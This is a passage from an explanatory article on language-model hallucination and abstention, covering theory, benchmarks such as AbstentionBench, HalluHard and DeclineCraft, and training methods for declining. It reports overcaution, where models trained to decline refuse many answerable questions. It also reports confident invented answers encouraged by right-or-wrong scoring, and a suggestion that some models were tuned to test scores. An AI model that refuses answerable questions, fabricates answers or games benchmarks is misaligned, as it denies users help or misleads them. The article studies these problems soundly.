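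error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying − (number of valid statements / number of false ones) − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training text. Cross-entropy training tends to keep δ small, because if the totals differed, scaling the model's probabilities for those statements up or down would lower the loss.

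The factor of 2 comes from how the test is composed. Each false statement above the threshold has a weight in the test equal to half the threshold, but the model writes it with at least the threshold probability, so it adds at least twice as much to the writing errors as to the test errors. True statements below the threshold make up half as much of the test as of the training text. If δ is small, the model puts about as much total probability below the threshold as the training text does. The few true statements there can take up very little of that probability, so nearly all of it goes to false ones.

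If a person's birthday did not appear in the training data, there are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold, so the classifier rejects every date, including the true one. This gives it an error rate of 0.5. As δ is zero here, the formula gives a writing error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent. The model's actual rate is 364/365, also 99.7 per cent.

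A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. The theorem allows this because δ would then be close to 1, as the training text seldom declines to give a birthday. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A program that answered only from a stored list or with a calculator, and declined every other question, would never hallucinate. Errors are inevitable only for a model that gives definite answers to questions it can't learn to answer as often as its training text does.

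### Facts that appear once in the training text

The same argument gives an estimate of how many errors to expect. Suppose the training text contains ten birthday statements, with five about Einstein, three about a film star and one about each of two private individuals. The singleton rate is the share of statements whose subject appears only once, here 2 out of 10. Alan Turing showed that this share estimates the probability that the next statement from the same source will be about someone not yet mentioned. About 20 per cent of further birthday questions would then be about people missing from the training text, whose birthdays the model could only guess.

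For N statements of this kind, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99 per cent probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 / (number of wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With ten statements, the third term is so large that the bound is useless. With a singleton rate of 20 per cent and a δ of zero, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least about 8 per cent for a million birthday statements and about 18 per cent for 100 million. The paper also describes a simple method that comes close to the bound by memorising every birthday in the training text and guessing at random for everyone else, declining as often as the training text does.

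The bound requires facts that follow no pattern and have many possible wrong answers. If a branch could open at any of ten hours, each question would have nine wrong answers. The second term would then be 0.22, which is larger than the singleton rate, so the theorem would guarantee nothing. The questions must also come from the same source as the training text. Kalai and colleagues list out-of-distribution questions only as a further cause of errors, and give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. Their theorem therefore applies to unfamiliar questions, such as one about a stranger's birthday, but does not explain how an assistant responds to "Is the shop hiring?"

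*Innovation* (2026) points out a limitation of Kalai and Vempala's 2024 framework, which treats any statement that the source of the training documents could produce as a fact, whether or not it is true. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it wrote a true sentence that Wikipedia doesn't contain. The 2025 extension of the framework instead divides statements into valid and false ones from the start, so a new true sentence can count as valid. It still assumes error-free training text, but Kalai and colleagues expect the errors in real text to make models worse.

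### Benchmarks that give no credit for declining

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the most widely used benchmarks work against this, because they give one point for a right answer and zero for everything else. Under that scoring, declining to answer is never the best choice, however unsure the model is.

An appendix to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examines ten influential benchmarks from mid-2025. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". They include GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which are sets of very difficult exam questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix software faults. The exception is WildBench, where another language model marks replies to real users from 1 to 10. But a reply that doesn't help the user may get 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6. Automatic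 markers also sometimes accept a long wrong answer as correct, which can further reward guessing.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the appendix mentions other tests that give credit for declining to answer. One is a test of social bias in which the right answer to many questions is that it can't be determined. But these tests rarely appear on the leaderboards that developers quote when they release a model. Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but that doesn't measure invented answers, because a model that was always wrong and always stated zero confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

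OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

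The last two rows apply the formula to OpenAI's percentages. The older model, o4-mini, ranks higher on accuracy, though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of 0.05 points for each wrong answer would reverse the order. o4-mini answered 51 more questions per 100, and if the two models knew the same facts, only two of those extra answers were right. The models probably didn't know exactly the same facts, so this is a rough estimate of what guessing added.

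Even the newer model was right only 46 per cent of the time when it answered, so with a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer it would have scored higher by declining every question. But nobody had told either model about a penalty, so neither could adjust for one.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose to fix this by adding the scoring rule to each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a target t, since a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This is the threshold rule in reverse. A target of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, and 0.9 means a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 the paper gives the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

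If the penalty is hidden, no single model can be best for every use, because a model that declines often does better under a high penalty and one that rarely declines does better under a low penalty. One model can do well at every setting if the question includes the penalty. An assistant that is 70 per cent confident about Mill Road should answer "9 am" at a target of 0.5 and decline at 0.75. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and testers can check for it by asking the same questions at several targets and comparing the shares of right and wrong answers. It doesn't require the model to state a probability, and users may find it more natural than being told there is a 70 per cent chance of 9 am.

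They want established benchmarks such as SWE-bench to adopt these targets. Ideally, the penalty for a wrong answer would match the harm it does in practice, but that harm varies too much between uses for a general test. A wrong dose of medicine, for example, can do far more harm than a wrong opening time that wastes a customer's journey. They therefore accept a somewhat arbitrary penalty as long as the instructions state it.

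### Objections to the argument

The threshold rule dates back to at least the 1950s, when the same comparison of penalties appeared in the theory of classifiers with a reject option, which can pass a doubtful case to a person. Some exams have applied the rule too, including India's engineering entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. In 2018, SQuAD 2.0 gave systems credit for leaving unanswerable questions unanswered. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge earlier work on penalties for wrong answers. OpenAI argues that adding a few more tests of this kind isn't enough, because models will keep learning to guess as long as the main leaderboards reward it.

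That reply answers the charge of unoriginality but depends on the untested claim that models would guess less if the leaderboards changed. In a talk about *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical". The SimpleQA comparison supports part of the claim, since the model that declined more had slightly lower accuracy. But OpenAI released that model while the leaderboards still rewarded guessing, so developers can evidently make a model more cautious before the leaderboards change.

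A penalty also works only if the model's confidence reflects its accuracy. One of the overconfident classifiers described earlier was 97 per cent confident but right 70 per cent of the time. At a target of 0.9, it would answer every such question and lose an average of 2 points on each. Training with the penalty might eventually correct this, but just stating the penalty in the instructions would not.

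Kalai and colleagues admit that the scoring scheme is crude in other ways. It treats a biography with one wrong date the same as one that is wrong throughout. It also can't detect a reply based on a misreading of an ambiguous question, because the intended meaning appears in neither the question nor the reply. Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since under right-or-wrong scoring a guess still scores better than declining when the search finds nothing.

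### How often models declined in AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues measured how often models decline when they should. They built AbstentionBench from 20 of the 82 candidate datasets they found in the research literature. It contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, sorted into six scenarios. The examples in the table are invented.

| Scenario | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | "What will lamps cost in 2060?" |
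| False premise | "Why did the shop stop selling lamps?" (it still sells them) |
| Stale information | "Who manages the shop now?" (the manager changed after training) |
| Subjective | "Is the blue lamp nicer than the green one?" |
| Missing context | "What do they cost together?" (no prices given) |
| Unclear intent | "When is the next public holiday?" (no country given) |

For some of the maths and science questions, they took a problem with a few sentences of background and deleted everything before the final question. They also kept the original to measure accuracy on problems the model could solve.

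Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention. The researchers labelled 300 replies by hand, used half to develop the judge, and found that it agreed with their labels on 88 per cent of the rest. Larger judges did no better overall. One weakness is that the judge was told whether the model should have declined. It was also told that this label could be wrong, but the label may still have made it more likely to count a reply as an abstention when one was expected. That would make all the models look better than they were, but would probably affect comparisons between them less.

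The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined. The 20 models averaged between 43 and 71 per cent across the datasets. When they declined, they were nearly always right to do so. Llama 3.1's recall was 66 per cent with 8 billion parameters, 64 with 70 billion and 68 with 405 billion.

These figures are weak evidence about how models handle questions outside their training data. Twelve of the 20 datasets consist of questions with missing context, and several others contain false premises or matters of opinion. To decline "What do they cost together?", a model has to notice that the prices are missing, but it doesn't need to know what it learned in training. The questions about recent events are closer to the Mill Road problem. The models are also from 2024 and early 2025.

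### Reasoning models that declined less

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering, with the ordinary chat models their developers built them from. The table also includes two OpenAI models, which are not a matched pair.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 | 66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, made from it | 81 | 46 |
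| Qwen2.5 32B | 75 | 71 |
| s1.1, made from it | 80 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 69 |
| o1, a reasoning model | 80 | 66 |

Reasoning training reduced recall by 20 points in one pair and 28 in the other. Recall also fell on maths and science questions, the main focus of this training. The models often made up the missing information and then solved the resulting problem.

These results are only indirect evidence about the effect of rewards, because the DeepSeek model in the comparison learned by copying a larger model's written reasoning, and s1.1's developers trained it in a similar way. The results show what happens when a model imitates confident solutions. The o1 result also suggests that a model can reason at length and still decline about as often as an ordinary one, although OpenAI has not published enough about o1's training to explain why.

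Longer reasoning didn't help s1.1 to decline. Raising its reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its recall stayed level on one set of maths problems and fell on another. Changing o1's reasoning effort had no consistent effect. On the science questions, its recall was 63 per cent at low effort, 78 at medium and 60 at high.

The reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. When the judge also read the reasoning, it found more abstentions, but more of them were on questions the model should have answered. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward for correct answers biases models towards definite replies. Their explanation fits the formula for declining under right-or-wrong rewards, but they did not test it by changing the reward.

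### Recall after each stage of training

Tülu 3 offers more direct evidence because its developers published the model after each stage of training. They started from the pretrained Llama 3.1 and trained it in the usual order, first on instructions, then on preferences between replies, and finally by reinforcement learning with rewards for verifiably correct answers.

| Stage | Accuracy, 8B (%) | Recall, 8B (%) | Accuracy, 70B (%) | Recall, 70B (%) |
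|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 42 | 44 | 50 | 49 |
| After instructions | 65 | 43 | 70 | 57 |
| After preferences | 74 | 53 | 79 | 67 |
| After checkable rewards | 75 | 51 | 79 | 66 |

The final stage lowered recall by 2 points in the smaller model and 1 in the larger. The theory predicts a drop, but this one is small, and the stage also did little to improve accuracy. In the experiments by Shi, Zhao and Song described earlier, reinforcement learning on solvable maths problems nearly eliminated declining in one model. The two results need not conflict, since Tülu's rewards also covered following instructions and the amount of training may have differed, but they show that the size of the harm depends on the details of the training.

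A sharp fall on questions with missing context is not visible in the averages. It happened during instruction training, before any rewards. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the instruction data contained few questions of this kind. The data did include examples from CoCoNot, one of the benchmark's datasets, so Tülu had some training for parts of the test. Llama 3.1's own 8B chat version, which started from the same pretrained model, had a recall of 66 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the finished Tülu. Differences in chat training can therefore affect recall far more than the final reward stage did here.

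### Newer models

Some newer tests check long answers instead of short ones. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model asked follow-up questions, and the models under test had to cite a source for each factual claim. For all but the programming questions, an automatic judge split the replies into claims, looked up the sources and read their full text. A claim counted as a hallucination if its source did not exist or did not support it. On about 120 claims, the judge agreed with two human readers 97.0 per cent of the time on whether the source was right and 87.9 per cent of the time on whether it supported the claim.

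The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that, without web search, the hallucination rate was about 60 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, 53.8 for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 71.8 for GPT-5 and 85.1 for the small GPT-5-nano. With search, it was about 30 per cent for Opus and 38.2 for GPT-5.2 Thinking. On the research questions, search reduced Opus's rate of wrong or non-existent sources from 38.6 to 7 per cent, but 29.5 per cent of its claims still went beyond what the source supported.

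These rates do not measure how often the models mislead people in ordinary use. Fan and colleagues chose difficult subjects, and asking a model for exact citations without web search makes it more likely to invent them. The scoring also favours caution, whereas scoring on accuracy alone rewards guessing. The rate is the share of claims that are unsupported, so a model can lower it by leaving out doubtful claims or saying very little, with no penalty for being less helpful.

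Models hallucinated more in longer conversations, except in programming. Between 3 and 20 per cent of the wrong references in a model's first reply reappeared later. Reasoning generally reduced the hallucination rate, but more reasoning did not always help, partly because longer answers contained more claims. Two Chinese reasoning models that do well on other benchmarks, Kimi-K2-Thinking and GLM-4.7-Thinking, were among the worst. The Decoder suggests that their developers may have optimised them for test scores. That would fit Kalai and colleagues' argument, but nobody has shown that it is the cause.

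*HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark that checks replies against small artificial worlds with known facts, includes slightly newer models. On its 12 hardest settings, it reports average hallucination rates of 17.1 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 17.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, both in thinking mode, and 19.5 per cent for Opus 4.6 without thinking. The older o3 had the lowest of these rates, at 15.5 per cent, so newer models were not clearly better. The 12 settings were those on which several models had done badly, so the rates would presumably be lower on the full benchmark.

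Neither of these averages separates models that guess from models that decline. Fan and colleagues tested when models do each, using 350 short questions, some about invented things and others about obscure real ones, such as rarely cited papers and works in local galleries. The models tended to decline the questions about invented things but made up answers far more often when the subject was real and obscure. The researchers explain that training supplies fragments of information about obscure subjects, enough to prompt an answer but too little to make it correct. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false answer about Andrej Karpathy's papers may have had a similar cause.

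This complicates testing models with invented subjects, which Jung and Gonen's results seemed to support. An assistant that declines nine out of ten questions about made-up branches might still guess much more often about the Mill Road branch if its training data mentioned that branch once or twice without giving the opening hours.

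## Getting a model to decline, and what it costs

The shop can make its assistant decline without retraining it. A separate check gives every message a score, such as the model's confidence in its reply, and sends "I can't help with that" when the score is below a threshold. Alternatively, the shop can train the model to write that reply itself. Either way, the assistant will also decline some questions that it would have answered correctly, and the number of these varies considerably between methods.

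### The reject option and the risk-coverage curve

Statisticians call the choice to decline a reject option. C. K. Chow worked out its theory in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). The best rule declines whenever the probability of the most likely class is below a fixed threshold, and no other rule that declines equally often makes fewer errors. The result assumes that the probabilities are correct and that every input belongs to one of the listed classes, but a question about jobs belongs to none of them.

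A risk-coverage curve shows how well a score works in practice. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Each threshold gives one point on the curve. Suppose ten customers write to the shop, and the simplest assistant's confidence in its replies is 0.98, 0.96, 0.93, 0.90, 0.87, 0.81, 0.74, 0.69, 0.61 and 0.57. The replies at 0.87, 0.61 and 0.57 are wrong. (The 0.87 is the reply to "Is the shop hiring?", and the 0.57 is the reply to "Vacancies?")

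| Threshold | Coverage | Risk | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 30% | 0 |
| 0.65 | 80% | 12.5% | 0 |
| 0.85 | 50% | 20% | 3 |
| 0.90 | 40% | 0% | 3 |

A threshold of 0.65 removes two errors without losing any correct answers. Raising it to 0.85 makes things worse, because the assistant declines three questions it had right and still sends the opening hours to the job seeker. A perfect score would rank all seven right answers above the three wrong ones, so the risk would be zero at 70 per cent coverage. A score unrelated to correctness would leave the risk near 30 per cent at any coverage.

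### Confidence, energy and distance

The confidence score in this example is the maximum softmax probability, the simplest choice and the usual baseline. It ignores the overall level of the model's raw scores, so 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 gave the same 0.69 as −9.0, −7.8 and −9.7.

Energy-based detection keeps the overall level of the scores. It uses the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials, log[exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃)], which is the negative of the energy. This is 2.57 for the first set of scores and −7.43 for the other, so a threshold can separate them. For "Vacancies?" it is 1.46, lower than for the genuine question about returns. But for "Is the shop hiring?" it is 3.13, higher than for the genuine question, because "shop" adds so much to the score for opening hours. The measure also has the same problem as ReLU networks far from their training data. In the single-input network described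 earlier, it grows from 1.3 at x = 1 to 10 at x = 10, so inputs look more familiar the further they are from the training data.

Other detectors use the hidden state instead of the scores. They measure how far a message's hidden state is from those of the training examples, usually scaled by how much the examples vary in each direction. Suppose the hidden states for opening hours have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another. A message 3 units from their centre in the first direction is 1.5 standard deviations away, while a message 1 unit from it in the second is 10 standard deviations away and probably belongs to a different kind.

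A distance-based detector can catch a strange message that gets a confident reply, but like the radial layer described earlier, it fails if the network places the hiring question among those about opening hours. It may also decline a question the assistant could have answered, such as one about opening hours whose unusual wording places it far from every example.

### Agreement among sampled answers

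A language model's token probabilities are hard to use as a confidence score because the probability of an answer is split among its possible wordings, such as "9 am", "nine o'clock" and "We open at nine". A common solution is to sample several replies, group those with the same meaning and measure how much the replies agree.

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) groups replies by meaning, using a second network trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. Two replies go in the same group if each implies the other. For the Mill Road branch, ten samples might contain seven replies that mean 9 am, two that mean 10 am and one that means 8.30. The usual summary is semantic entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of replies in group i. It is 0.80 here, compared with 0 if all ten replies mean the same thing and 2.30 if they all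 mean different things.

Entropy gives one number for the whole question. An and Xu prefer to score each reply by the size of its group, so "9 am", with seven matching replies, counts as confident, and "10 am", with two, counts as doubtful.

Checking whether samples agree works best when wrong answers vary, as they would for a stranger's birthday. It fails when the model has a strong default answer. If fine-tuning has taught the assistant that branches open at 9 am, all ten samples may give that time even if the model has no information about Mill Road. The method also takes about ten times as much computing per question, which matters to a shop with a busy website.

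### Extra classes and outside examples

These scores don't use examples of questions the assistant should decline, but training can provide them. The obvious change to the three-reply classifier is to add a fourth class, "none of these". Its training examples have to represent everything else that customers might write. Classifiers trained on CLINC150 with 250 such examples still missed many out-of-scope questions.

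A variant trains the model, without adding a class, to give all three replies equal probability on the outside examples, so that an ordinary confidence threshold will reject them. For the hiring question, the assistant's probabilities were 0.87, 0.07 and 0.05, and the target is 0.33 for each. The gradients are therefore 0.54, −0.26 and −0.28, so a training step lowers the score for opening hours and raises the other two.

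In the simplest assistant, that step lowers the numbers for "is", "the", "shop" and "hiring". Questions about opening hours then push the numbers for "is" and "shop" back up, so after many steps most of the remaining correction is in the number for "hiring". The assistant is now less confident about messages that contain "hiring", but it has learned nothing about "vacancies". It would still be confident about "Is the shop looking for staff?" if "looking" and "staff" never occurred in training. A pretrained network already represents these words as related, so it would also become less confident about other questions on hiring, but probably not about questions on parking or the weather.

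In language models, the counterpart to the extra class is a rejection token. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) mentions methods that add this token to the vocabulary and train the model to shift probability towards it when uncertain. These methods remove the need to collect outside questions, but the training still has to determine when the model is uncertain.

### Training on random noise first

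Jeonghwan Cheon and Se-Bum Paik of KAIST proposed a method in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that needs neither outside questions nor an extra class. They observed that a network with random starting parameters is often confident about one class before it has learned anything. They therefore train the network first on random noise paired with random labels, then on the real data.

Because the labels are unrelated to the noise, the network can do no better than make the same prediction for every input, giving equally common classes the same probability. The image classifiers memorised their labels by training repeatedly on one fixed set, but the network can't do this if the noise is new at every step. Cheon and Paik found that training on noise lowered confidence to chance level. After ordinary training, the networks' confidence matched their accuracy more closely than in networks that had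 skipped the noise, and they were less confident on inputs from outside the training data.

The method changes where training starts, but later training can still teach the network a misleading cue. Training on the shop's 1,000 questions would teach the network to link "shop" with opening hours whether or not it had first trained on noise. The method makes a classifier's confidence more accurate, but the classifier still needs a threshold below which it declines to answer. A result for classifiers also does not show that a language model first trained on noise would write "I don't know" after fine-tuning only on answers.

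### "I don't know" as the target answer

For language models, a more direct approach is to put "I don't know" into the fine-tuning data. R-Tuning first tests the model on questions with known answers. The training examples keep the correct answer where the model was right and replace it with an admission of ignorance where the model was wrong. Placing these admissions at random doesn't help. The model is then fine-tuned on the examples in the usual way.

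A single answer is a poor test of what a model knows. It may be a lucky guess, or it may be right but in a form the checker rejects. If the model would get a question right half the time, the label is close to random, and two nearly identical questions can end up with opposite targets. A stricter version of R-Tuning samples ten answers for each question and keeps only the questions with all ten right or all ten wrong. A question the model gets right 90 per cent of the time then has about a 35 per cent chance of being kept, and one it gets right half the time has about a 0.2 per cent chance.

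An, Lou and colleagues filter by hidden state instead. They trained a linear probe on the model's hidden states for 10,000 TriviaQA questions to predict whether it would answer correctly. They call the questions near the probe's boundary the gray zone. For fine-tuning, they kept only the quarter of the remaining questions farthest from the boundary and labelled each by the side it fell on.

Two F1 scores measure the results, one for answering and one for declining. An F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For declining, precision is the share of declined questions that the model should have declined, and recall is the share of questions it should have declined that it did. The table gives the harmonic mean of the two F1 scores for Llama 3 8B. All the models were trained on TriviaQA. The questions in Natural Questions come from Google searches, and those in SciQ come from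 science exams.

| Training data | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 |
| Labels from the probe, no filter | 75.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 |
| Labels from the probe, gray zone removed | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 |

Removing the gray zone added between 1.4 and 3.8 points. On Natural Questions, more of the gain came from using the probe's labels than from the filter. The improvement is consistent but modest, which suggests that noisy labels only partly explain why such models decline the wrong questions.

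### Rewards for declining

An and Xu used reinforcement learning instead of target answers. They asked the model for an answer followed by "sure" or "unsure", and treated "unsure" as declining. They rewarded "sure" when at least five of the model's ten sampled answers had the same meaning, and "unsure" when fewer did. They also rewarded correct answers, because otherwise the model could have received the full reward by giving the same wrong answer every time, followed by "sure".

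*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler scoring scheme. A right answer scores 1, an error scores 0, and declining scores c, a value between 0 and 1. Declining therefore has the higher expected score when the chance of being right is below c.

In their experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning often failed to reach that policy. The first test used mazes in which a small network could head for the goal or take an easy path to a safe square. With c at 0.4, the network stopped heading for the goal within a few updates when trained with either of two standard algorithms. With c at 0.1, it stopped using the safe square. The network reached the goal only about a fifth of the time when training began, so at 0.4 the safe square was the better choice, but a network that never heads for the goal can't get better at reaching it.

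A small calculation shows why it then stays stuck. Let p_S, p_F and p_E be the probabilities of success, of falling back on the safe option and of an error. Ordinary training raises the average reward, p_S + c × p_F. If the three probabilities are 0.001, 0.99 and 0.009 and c is 0.4, the average reward is 0.397, and the gradient that raises the score for success is

0.001 × (1 − 0.397) ≈ 0.0006

Arora and colleagues replaced the average reward with

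(1 − c) × log p_S + c × log(1 − p_E)

The logarithm of p_S falls without limit as success becomes rare, so the gradient no longer vanishes. In the same situation, the gradient is about 0.60, a thousand times larger. The method is called GracefulRL.

The larger gradient helps only if the model sometimes succeeds, because training estimates these probabilities from sampled attempts. When p_S is 0.001, 64 attempts have a 6 per cent chance of including a success. In the mazes, runs with 16 or 32 attempts per update still collapsed when c was 0.8, while runs with 64 did not.

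The new formula also changes the best policy. Suppose the model's chance of being right on a question is fixed at p. To maximise the formula, the model should always answer if p is at least c, and otherwise answer a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − p) of the time. At c = 0.8 and p = 0.5, that is 40 per cent of the time, whereas the original reward favours always declining. Under this policy, the probability of an error on any one question is at most 1 − c. The calculation leaves out that a trained model can do better by declining only after its reasoning has gone wrong.

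Arora and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, using five values of c at once. Each problem ended with an instruction that matched the value of c, from "always attempt an answer" at 0 to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing" at 0.8. On problems from AIME, an American competition, the most careful setting cut the 4-billion-parameter model's error rate from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent, but also lowered its success rate by 3.1 percentage points.

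If the model answered every problem at the boldest setting, it got 20.9 per cent right, so the 3.1-point fall in success means it lost about one in seven of its right answers. At the careful setting, it would have answered about 27 per cent of the problems and got two-thirds of those right. That is a large improvement in accuracy, but its answers were still far from reliable.

Rewarding a safe option can even raise the success rate. In the puzzle game Minesweeper, the safe outcome was to avoid the mines without finishing the board. A model trained with c at 0.5 solved 77.4 per cent of the puzzles and hit a mine or made another fatal mistake in 6.0 per cent. Without a reward for playing safe, the model solved 67.4 per cent and made a fatal mistake in 17.0 per cent. Arora and colleagues suggest that caution kept the model in positions where it could still win, a benefit that a question with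 a single answer does not offer.

### The price of declining in DeclineCraft

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, used 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft to test whether systems decline questions they can't answer and still answer the ones they can. They split a Minecraft wiki's pages at 31 March 2025 and let the systems search only the older pages. A language model wrote 700 questions answerable from the older pages and 300 about later additions, such as how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The older pages cover leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, so a search finds closely related text but not the answer.

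A reply counted as a correct abstention only if it stated that the information was missing. One model's reply that copper horse armour was not a recognised item in the game did not count, because an item missing from old pages may still exist. A language model sorted the replies, and its labels matched the majority view of three human readers on 96 per cent of a sample of 70.

Searching once raised the average rate of correct abstention from 17.1 to 56.4 per cent across 27 models in 40 configurations. The models also attempted more of the answerable questions, up from 90.6 to 97.3 per cent. A system with better information can therefore decline more unanswerable questions without attempting fewer answerable ones.

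Allowing models to request up to two more rounds of search undid some of the benefit. Correct abstention fell to 46.4 per cent, while answer accuracy rose only from 68.5 to 69.3 per cent. After a single search, one model correctly declined a question about a new creature called the Sulfur Cube. After further searches, it found the page for the Magma Cube and answered as if the two were the same. Thakur and colleagues also put a short scene from the game before every question. Removing these scenes raised correct abstention from 50.9 to 57.4 per cent in the ten models they tested. A familiar context makes it harder for a model to detect that a fact is missing, as the word "shop" does in the hiring question.

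They then tested three models that other researchers had trained to decline. The two Trust-Align models were trained to answer only from retrieved documents. Abstain-R1 was trained by reinforcement learning to say when it didn't know an answer and what information was missing. The table compares these models with the Qwen2.5 chat models they came from, each using a single search.

| Model | Correct abstentions (%) | Answerable questions attempted (%) | Answer accuracy (%) |
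|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7 | about 98 | 49.1 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3 | 43.6 | 22.7 |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7 | 73.1 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.0 | about 96 | 57.9 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7 | 42.7 | 24.5 |

Accuracy is the average score over all 700 answerable questions, where declining scores zero. The two approximate figures are each model's accuracy divided by its accuracy on the questions it attempted.

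Trust-Align 3B declined 395 of the 700 questions that had answers. The search had found the right passage for 91 per cent of the 700, so the model had that passage for at least 332 of the 395 it declined. The original Qwen model averaged 43.2 per cent on the declined questions, which implies about 57 per cent on those Trust-Align attempted, so Trust-Align had only a weak tendency to decline harder questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted was 52.2 per cent, hardly better than the original's 50.3. On a risk-coverage curve for the answerable questions, coverage fell by more than half while risk barely fell.

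The large gain on the unanswerable questions may still justify the loss. Over the whole test, Trust-Align gave about 159 right answers and 178 wrong or unfounded replies, compared with about 344 and 532 for the original. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses c points and declining scores zero, Trust-Align scores higher than the original when c is above 0.52. But when c is above 0.89, a system that declined every question would beat both. The training is therefore worthwhile only in the narrow range between 0.52 and 0.89, at least when three in ten questions are unanswerable.

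The test was also stricter than the one Trust-Align's developers intended. They trained their model to decline whenever the documents did not state the answer, while DeclineCraft also accepts answers from memory. Thakur and colleagues present the comparison as a measure of how the training carries over to a new setting, and it doesn't show how well the models do the job they were trained for.

Abstain-R1 lost much less, but its results depended heavily on the prompt. The researchers tested it with the same instructions its developers had used in training. When they gave those instructions to the original Qwen model, with no further training, it correctly declined 75.7 per cent of the unanswerable questions and attempted 75.9 per cent of the others. The instructions accounted for 40 of the 52 points between Abstain-R1 and Qwen without them, so it makes sense for a shop to try better instructions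 before paying for training.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that this kind of fine-tuning moves a model along the existing trade-off between declining unanswerable questions and attempting answerable ones, without improving that trade-off. The results for Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters and no such fine-tuning in the study, support this conclusion. The model correctly declined 83.3 per cent of the unanswerable questions and attempted 95.7 per cent of the rest. It is ten times the size of the smaller models, but size had no significant association with correct abstention across the 20 open models in the study. The study included only three models trained to decline, two of them by the same method, so the conclusion may not hold for every method.

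### Declining too much on new kinds of question

When a model learns to decline from one set of questions, what it learned may not generalise to others. It may decline questions it could answer, or answer questions it should decline. An and Xu trained Llama 3 8B on ParaRel, a set of fill-in-the-gap facts, and then tested it on other kinds of question. The table gives the percentage of all questions it answered correctly, so a declined question counts the same as a wrong answer.

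| Method | ParaRel | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 48.8 | 68.4 | 37.1 | 65.3 |
| R-Tuning | 40.5 | 26.3 | 10.8 | 14.6 |
| "I don't know" targets chosen by semantic entropy | 45.9 | 24.0 | 9.4 | 9.2 |
| Rewards, with the same training data | 35.1 | 47.3 | 13.0 | 46.4 |
| Rewards for matching confidence to agreement | 59.4 | 61.7 | 21.7 | 52.4 |

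R-Tuning reduced correct answers by about eight points on ParaRel and by more than fifty on the science questions. The model had learned to decline questions that did not look like ParaRel, whether or not it could answer them. The methods in the middle two rows start from the same data, but one trains the model to copy targets and the other trains it with rewards. The model trained with rewards kept about twice as many correct answers on TriviaQA and five times as many on SciQ, though fewer on ParaRel. An and Xu's method, in the last row, did best overall but still lost correct answers on every new question set.

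The breadth of the training questions also seems to matter. An, Lou and colleagues applied R-Tuning to the same Llama model but used TriviaQA, which covers general knowledge. The model's F1 score for answering was 69.9 on SciQ, compared with 32.1 after training on ParaRel, and 47.0 on Natural Questions, compared with 31.2. The studies used different judges and training settings, so we can't attribute the whole difference to breadth. Still, a model trained to decline on a wide range of questions should be less likely to decline just because a question's format is unusual.

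### Declining too little on new kinds of question

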